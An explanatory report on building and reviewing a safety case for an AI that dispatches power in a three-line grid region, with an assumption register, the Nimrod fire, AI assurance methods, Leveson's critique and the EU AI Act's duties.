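An author can deal with a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, or accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the author has done one of these for every potential defeater. Changing the system is often the most convincing answer. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Arguing that the core contains too little fissile material is more convincing than calculating that an explosion is improbable. The 60 MW floor on local generation similarly makes doubts about the AI's generation commands largely irrelevant to the import limit.

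Nobody can prove that a search for defeaters has found them all. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. The company could pay a separate team to argue that a blackout in the region is likely within five years, and see how strong a case it can make.

### An assumption register for the three-line region

A diagram has little room for the history of an assumption, so the company also needs a register of assumptions. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to list 16 things that the record of a defeater should contain, including who raised it, where it applies, what should trigger a new assessment and what risk remains. The register should contain much the same information about each assumption.

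The first part of the register states each assumption and the support for it. The test results are invented.

| Assumption | Exact statement | Faults covered | Faults excluded | Evidence | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line losses | After one line disconnects, no other line does so for 25 minutes | Unrelated faults on single lines | Storms, shared towers, breakers that stick | Of the last 100 line losses, one involved a second line | 99% of line losses |
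| Reserve | Within 25 minutes of a line loss, local generators can bring imports down to 100 MW | Loss of any one line with demand up to 260 MW | Generator breakdowns, fuel shortages | 49 of 50 test runs succeeded | 98% of line losses |
| Other plants | All 12 plants in the region obey their grid-code duties: they stay connected through voltage dips and absorb reactive power as instructed | Up to six dips in two minutes | Wrong relay settings, rooftop solar panels | Engineers have checked nine plants; three have only certificates | None for the three unchecked plants |
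| Line limits | Each line can carry 100 MW, and the relays at both ends leave it connected up to that flow | Ordinary summer and winter weather | Heatwaves, unannounced relay changes | Engineers have read the settings at both ends | 99%: one error in the last 100 checks |
| Generation floor | The generators' own controls keep total output at or above 60 MW, whatever the AI sends | Any generation command from the AI | Generator breakdowns, commands through a maintenance login | 3,000 hostile test commands, none successful | At least 99.9%, with 95% confidence |
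| Gate's data | The gate's data are independent of the AI's: no single fault makes both the line sensors and the state estimate wrong | A false, frozen or missing state estimate | Errors in line limits and relay settings, which both use | Wiring inspection; 300 tests with false estimates, all detected | At least 99%, with 95% confidence |
| Load shedding | If the last line is overloaded, local equipment disconnects 100 MW before the line's relay acts | Loss of any two lines | Hours when the chosen districts use less than 100 MW | Timing tests; a year of meter readings | 97% of hours |

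The second part is for the people who have to keep the assumptions true.

| Assumption | What else depends on it | Monitoring | Owner | Expires | What remains guaranteed if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line losses | How often the region needs tier 2 | Storm warnings; a count of joint losses | Head of network planning | After a year, or when lines share a new route | Tier 2: at most 100 MW loses supply, for half an hour |
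| Reserve | The 25-minute limit for line losses; the half-hour limit in tier 2 | A live display of available reserve | Generation manager | After three months | Supply continues until another line fails; staff may have to disconnect customers first |
| Other plants | Voltage limits and reserve | Alarms for unexplained disconnections and for plants that absorb too little | Connections manager, with a contact at each plant | After a year, or when an owner changes a setting | Whatever the region can withstand without the plants in doubt |
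| Line limits | The 200 MW import limit, the generation floor, the gate and load shedding | Air temperature; notices of work at either end | Protection engineer | After a year, or after work on a relay | If each line can carry only 80 MW, N-1 for imports up to 160 MW |
| Generation floor | Tier 1, for any generation command from the AI | Alarm when output falls below 60 MW | Plant control engineer | When anyone changes the generators' controls | Supply continues until a line fails, then perhaps only tier 3 |
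| Gate's data | Approval of the AI's commands | Comparison with the state estimate every minute | Protection engineer, outside the AI team | When anyone changes the sensors or the gate's software | The generation floor still keeps imports at or below 200 MW |
| Load shedding | Tier 2 | Live demand in the chosen districts | Emergency planning manager | After six months | Tier 3: everyone has power again within 24 hours |

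The entry on line limits deserves the most attention because four other protections rely on it. If the real limit is 80 MW, the generation floor is too low, the gate approves too much and the load-shedding scheme disconnects too few customers. A simple list of protections would not show that they depend on the same limit.

The company can use the coverage figures to decide what to improve first. After a line loss, the assumption about a second line fails 1 percent of the time and the assumption about reserve fails 2 percent of the time, so better generator tests would do more than better tower inspections. Adding the two percentages shows that at least one assumption fails after at most 3 percent of line losses, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. With three line losses a year, that is at most about once in 11 years.

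However, the estimate of 99 percent for line losses is based on only one double loss. With so little data, the true share of double losses could be almost 5 percent, in which case the region would need tier 2 once in seven years instead of once in 33. NASA (2016) examined methods that combine such figures into one level of confidence for a whole safety case and found that they can give implausible results. The register should therefore keep each figure next to its evidence, so that readers can see which figures have little support.

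No figure exists for the three unchecked plants, so the company cannot calculate a total for tier 1. It can avoid relying on them by assuming they disconnect whenever a line fails. If they produce 15 MW together, imports must stay at or below 185 MW and the generation floor must rise to 75 MW. On a night when importing that power would be cheaper, the extra 15 MW costs €750 an hour, or €6,000 over eight hours. Sending an engineer to read three relays is probably cheaper than a few such nights.

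Expiry dates matter more for AI than for most equipment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update in ways that the owner does not control. The owner therefore cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. No entry in the region's register relies on the AI's measured error rate, so an update does not by itself invalidate any of them.

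### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the conclusion of Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, that with proper skill and care the people preparing the safety case would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

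The people who prepared the case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But much of that record came from different conditions. The aircraft had aged, the air force was using it more heavily, and the fire followed mid-air refuelling. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. An Assurance 2.0 reviewer would call those leaks a rebutting defeater, because they were evidence against the assumption.

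*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case process failed. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and few there knew the case existed. In the finished case, 40 percent of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that proved fatal. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

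Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety, but the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. In the three-line region, dispatchers and relay technicians should therefore help write the register. A dispatcher may know that a certain plant drops out in thunderstorms, which a consultant working from the grid code would not know.

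### Questions for a reviewer

Some sentences in a safety case sound reassuring but leave out the assumption that matters.

| Statement in the case | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|
| "The region is N-1 secure." | Which failures are on the list, and which limits did the software check: line flows, voltages, stability? |
| "The simulation shows no overload." | Which relay settings and automatic controls does the model include, and who compared them with the equipment? |
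| "All plants comply with the grid code." | Who tested them, and what happens if three of them do not comply? |
| "The gate agrees with the AI 99.9 percent of the time." | Which measurements, models and databases do they share? |
| "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated." | Who looked for hazards, and how well does each measure work? |
| "The AI has run for two years without an incident." | How many line losses did it face, and has anyone changed it since? |
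| "Staff take over if the AI fails." | How many minutes do they need, and what keeps the region safe until then? |

The statement about N-1 can be true and still omit the danger. This happened in North Macedonia, where the rating did not cover voltage. A reviewer would have found the gap by asking which limits the software had checked.

Assumptions inside a simulation are harder to find, because the text of the safety case may not mention them. Even careful reading would not have revealed that South Australia's wind farm models lacked the dip counter. The reviewer has to ask for the model's settings and compare a sample of them with the real equipment.

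Compliance with the rules is no substitute for evidence in a safety case. The Iberian blackout showed that some plants may not comply, and that the rules may be too weak even if they all do.

At three line losses a year, an AI that has run for two years without an incident has handled about six. Six successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of almost 40 percent per line loss.

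Reviewers can also fail by checking only the paperwork. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who complained to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors followed paper trails without looking at what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A reviewer of the region's case could pick two entries from the register and visit the equipment. The reviewer could then ask the owner of a third entry what the company would still guarantee if the assumption were false, since an owner who cannot answer probably did not write the entry.

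### Methods for the AI part of the case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely known method from the University of York for systems that use machine learning. The method combines a development process with reusable patterns for the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

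AMLAS covers the learned component in detail, but according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it is based on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before deployment. Its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, according to the same paper. AMLAS would suit the region's demand forecaster, but it fits less well with a controller that learns by trial and reward or a general-purpose language model whose training data the company has never seen.

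*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places AMLAS within a larger argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). One part covers the whole system around the AI, including spare equipment, monitoring and human oversight. Other parts cover models trained for one purpose, general-purpose models, and ethics. Nearly everything in the region's register belongs to the part about the whole system. The register doesn't address whose electricity the load-shedding scheme cuts off, which belongs to the part about ethics. The company could meet its 100 MW target by always cutting off the same poor districts, and the technical argument would still be sound.

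Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced AI models, have also begun to write safety cases. These usually address a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, rather than its use in a particular plant. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that such cases take their name from safety engineering but not enough of its method. Their main criticism is that developers justify releasing a model by showing that tests found nothing wrong, whereas safety engineers build the argument from decisions made throughout a system's life, from first design to retirement. An aircraft is safe to fly, they write, because of how engineers designed it, not because test aircraft did not crash. They also criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to a claim without an argument connecting the two.

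This criticism applies to a company that runs a grid with somebody else's model. The company cannot supply evidence about how the developer trained the model, and test scores would not replace it. It can supply evidence about the whole life of the generation floor, the line sensors and the gate, which is a good reason to base the guarantee on them. Feakins and colleagues have not yet shown that their approach works for a frontier model. Their example covers only two hazards and takes its evidence from published research rather than a real system. Habli helped write both the BIG argument and the critique, so their agreement is not independent.

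### Leveson's doubts and a reply

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has investigated many major accidents, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the objections. People arguing that a system is safe look for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). They often write the argument after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. The work can also become paperwork that has little effect on safety.

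Haddon-Cave found all three problems in the Nimrod case, but still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some of the criticism wrongly assumes people always wait until the end of development to write a safety case. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also note that one could ask whether any safety activity is worth its cost, not just safety cases.

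The evidence does not settle whether safety cases work. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible, not because studies have proved that it works. Critics of safety cases can point to strong safety records elsewhere. Testimony in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* praises the strict safety programme that the United States Navy introduced in 1963, when it had been losing a submarine every two or three years on average. The Navy has since lost no submarine certified under the programme, although an uncertified one, the USS Scorpion, sank in 1968. This record shows that disciplined engineering can work, but not whether a safety case would have helped or hindered the programme.

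Another of Leveson's objections is harder to answer. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list, Leveson (2014) worries about rules that set a goal and let companies decide how to show they have met it. A review cannot help if engineers have no technique for finding out whether a system meets the goal. For example, no reviewer could confirm from existing tests that an AI makes fewer than one bad decision in a million. The region's company avoids this problem by relying on a floor that an engineer can test in an afternoon. The objection still stands on a national grid, where simple limits leave an AI with little to do.

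The MIT testimony adds that accidents can arise from interactions among components that have not failed. A register organised by faults could miss such accidents, including the simultaneous disconnection of the Virginia data centres in 2024. Entries should therefore describe behaviour, such as "stays connected through six dips in two minutes", and not just say that the equipment is in good order. The testimony also warns that after a quiet period people start to believe risk is falling, which is another reason to give each assumption an expiry date.

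### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From that date, suppliers must manage each system's risks throughout its life, document its design, have it record events automatically and make human oversight possible. Companies that use a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Suppliers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

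The Act may not cover every AI that dispatches power. The introductory text of the 2024 version describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. The region's gate would fit that description if it used AI. A controller that sets generator output all day might not, although the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A company should get legal advice on this well before December 2027.

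The Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, but it does not specify which faults or how many at once. Two suppliers could both comply even if one's controller withstands only a frozen sensor and the other's withstands any false measurement. The Act does not require a safety case either, so a buyer comparing the two would have to ask each supplier for its fault model.

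The guidance on AI in industrial control systems from CISA and its partners is advisory. Its four principles are to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The register would provide much of the material for the last two principles, because it records who owns each assumption and what happens when the assumption fails.

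Nuclear regulators go further by limiting what a safety case may claim. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the British regulator generally accepts no claim better than one common-cause failure per 100,000 demands, and it expects weaker claims for complex or novel systems. In 2024 the British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles for AI, which ask designers to consider how much autonomy an AI has and what would happen if it failed. If the three-line region's company adopted the British limit, it could not claim more than 99.999 percent coverage for the assumption that the gate's data are independent, however many sensors it installed. Its 300 tests so far support a claim of 99 percent.
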